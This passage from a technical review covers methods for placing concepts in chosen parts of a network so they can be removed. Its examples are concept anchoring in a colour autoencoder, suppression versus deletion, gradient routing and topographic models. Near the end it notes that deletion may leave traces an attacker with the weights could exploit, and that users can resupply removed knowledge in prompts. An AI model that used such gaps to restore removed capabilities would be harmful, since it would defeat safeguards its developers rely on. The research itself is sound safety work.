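This method needs no labels beyond the source of each text, but it assigns places to documents rather than concepts. Medical knowledge that appears in many articles should end up in the shared units, where switching off one article's units won't remove it. The method also requires choosing which article's units to activate. The tests supplied the correct title, which an ordinary question doesn't include.

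### Anchoring a concept to a direction

Instead of masking gradients, a designer can add terms to the loss that pull a concept's activations towards a chosen direction. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025), Fraser and Wielopolski did this for the colour red in a small autoencoder. The network encodes a colour's red, green and blue values as four or five numbers, then rebuilds the colour from that code. It rescales every code to length 1, so all codes lie on the surface of a sphere.

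Their loss is

L = L_task + λ_sep Ω_sep + Σ_k ℓ_k λ_k Ω_k

L_task is the error in the rebuilt colour, and each λ sets the strength of a term. The sum runs over the terms that position concepts, and ℓ_k is 1 if term k applies to the current example and 0 if it doesn't. If ẑ is the rescaled code and v the direction chosen for red, the main terms are

Ω_sep = average of (ẑ_i · ẑ_j)^100 over all pairs in a batch

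Ω_anchor = 1 − ẑ · v

Ω_anti-anchor = max(0, ẑ · v)

The separation term stops codes from bunching together. Because of the high power, a pair of codes with a similarity of 0.99 adds about 0.37 to the average, while a pair at 0.9 adds less than 0.0001. The anchor term applies only to examples labelled red and pulls them towards v. The anti-anchor term applies to every example, so it needs no labels. It pushes codes away from v to keep that direction free for red.

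Suppose v is (1, 0, 0, 0) and a colour has the code (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). If the colour is labelled red, its anchor penalty is 0.4. Its anti-anchor penalty is 0.6 whatever the label. The two penalties would work against each other on red examples if both were applied at full strength, so Fraser and Wielopolski emphasised the anti-anchor early in training and the anchor later.

Similar terms can attract a concept to a group of dimensions by penalising the squares of the entries outside that group, or clear the group for the concept by penalising the squares of the entries inside it. The researchers used the first kind in one network to arrange vivid colours into a colour wheel.

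Each network needed only about 83 labels for red among 96,064 training examples, or 0.09%, and the labels were deliberately noisy. Fraser and Wielopolski note that concept bottleneck models, an older design with one dimension for each concept on a list, originally required full supervision for those concepts.

### Suppressing red and deleting it

Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of the code that points along v while the network runs:

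ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v) v

In the example above, the code (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.8, 0, 0). Deletion instead permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the first dimension. Because the network rescales the code after that point, the result is (0, 1, 0, 0).

The table gives the rise in the mean squared error of the rebuilt colours. The errors for lime, purple, black, grey and white did not rise measurably in any column.

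| | Suppression, anchor only | Deletion, anchor only | Suppression, with anti-anchor | Deletion, with anti-anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the anchor alone, deletion destroyed cyan as well as red, apparently because the network represented cyan, the opposite of red, with negative values in the same dimension. Suppression left cyan unharmed even though its formula would also remove negative values, which suggests that the experiment subtracted only positive ones. In the second network, the anti-anchor and a term that cleared the whole first dimension kept cyan out of that dimension, and deletion then affected only red and colours close to it. Cloud and colleagues' 0.7-billion-parameter model had a similar problem, since other text had also come to depend on the units reserved for virology.

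Fraser and Wielopolski compare these errors with what they call theoretical bounds. If suppressing red leaves the decoder with no information and it outputs mid-grey, the error is 1/4. If deletion leaves a random colour, the expected error is 1/3. Both values are predictions rather than limits, since a network that output cyan for red would have an error of 1. The match still suggests that little information about red remained.

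The error should also fall predictably for colours less similar to red. For suppression, it followed the square of the colour's similarity to the anchor, so a colour half as similar to the anchor as red would have about a quarter of red's error. For deletion in the network with the anti-anchor, it followed the cube, so the same colour would have about an eighth of red's error.

These curves accounted for 99% and 98% of the variation in error, but only in networks chosen from 60 training runs partly for how well they fitted. Across all the runs, the average was 95% for suppression, with a spread of 2 percentage points, and 86% for deletion, with a spread of 15. Deletion was therefore less reliable, although it would matter most for a model whose weights are public.

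Deletion might also leave evidence of what was removed. Most of a red input's code lay along the deleted dimension, so what remains is short until the network rescales it. Somebody with access to the weights could look for unusually short codes to learn which inputs the edit had affected. Fraser and Wielopolski raise this risk but don't know whether an attacker could use it to recover the concept.

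The colour experiments did not include language models, which were left for future work. A colour can be described by three numbers, and its similarity to red is easy to calculate, while a concept such as deception depends on context, and people may disagree about which texts contain it. A GPT also has many layers that read from the same residual stream, so a designer would have to decide where to apply the terms, and the model could still carry the concept by another route.

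### Choosing between assigned and emergent places

A researcher using a TopoNet needs labeled texts only after training, to find a concept's region, and can correct the labels and try again. Assigning a concept a place requires labels before or during training, so correcting a mistake in them may mean training the model again.

Methods vary widely in how many labels they use. Cloud and colleagues routed California using only a text match, while GRAM used subject labels for whole documents. The 0.09% share for red may not carry over to language. In a training set of 10 billion tokens split into passages of 1,000 tokens, that share would be about 9,000 passages, which is practical to label for one concept. But nobody knows whether an abstract concept needs the same share as red, the same number of examples, or far more of both.

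A greater drawback of assigned places is that they cover only concepts someone named before training. If researchers discover a dangerous ability after training, no block of weights will have been reserved for it. A topographic sheet arranges all its units spatially, so researchers can look for a region for the new concept without retraining, though there may not be a compact one.

Adding more reserved places only partly solves this. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20 in their experiment with children's stories, deletion still worked but became slightly less effective. A designer also cannot cleanly separate subjects that overlap. Virology shares much of its content with general biology, so deleting the block reserved for virology will either leave some virology in the model or remove some biology too.

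For control, however, the evidence favours assigning concepts a place during training. Shilov and colleagues measured how much of the concept had leaked out of its block and how much retraining was needed to restore it. Roland and colleagues compared models after deletion with models never trained on the subject, at sizes up to 5 billion parameters. No comparable results exist for regions in topographic language models, and the training of those models includes no term that keeps a concept inside its region.

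Even a clean deletion is a limited safeguard. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt, as already happens with filtered models. Most of these experiments measure next-token loss, which may not show whether a model can still carry out a harmful task.

The reported drawbacks are moderate but hard to compare. Selective gradient masking slowed training on general knowledge by 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures). GRAM's modules added at most 10% to the active parameters of the feed-forward layers, and the model performed nearly as well on general text as an ordinary one. GRAM needed only a fifth of the computing power that data filtering would to offer five combinations of subjects, because filtering requires a separate training run for each combination. TopoLM's perplexity was 12% higher, but it lays out all of its units instead of making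 a few subjects removable.

A designer could also combine the two approaches by smoothing a c_fc sheet with TopoLoss and routing medical text to a chosen patch. The units around the patch might then learn related subjects such as biology. But the smoothness penalty would also make the read weights of units just outside the patch more like those of units just inside. Medical knowledge could therefore spread beyond the patch, even if every medical text were labeled, unless the designer switched off the penalty along the patch's edge.
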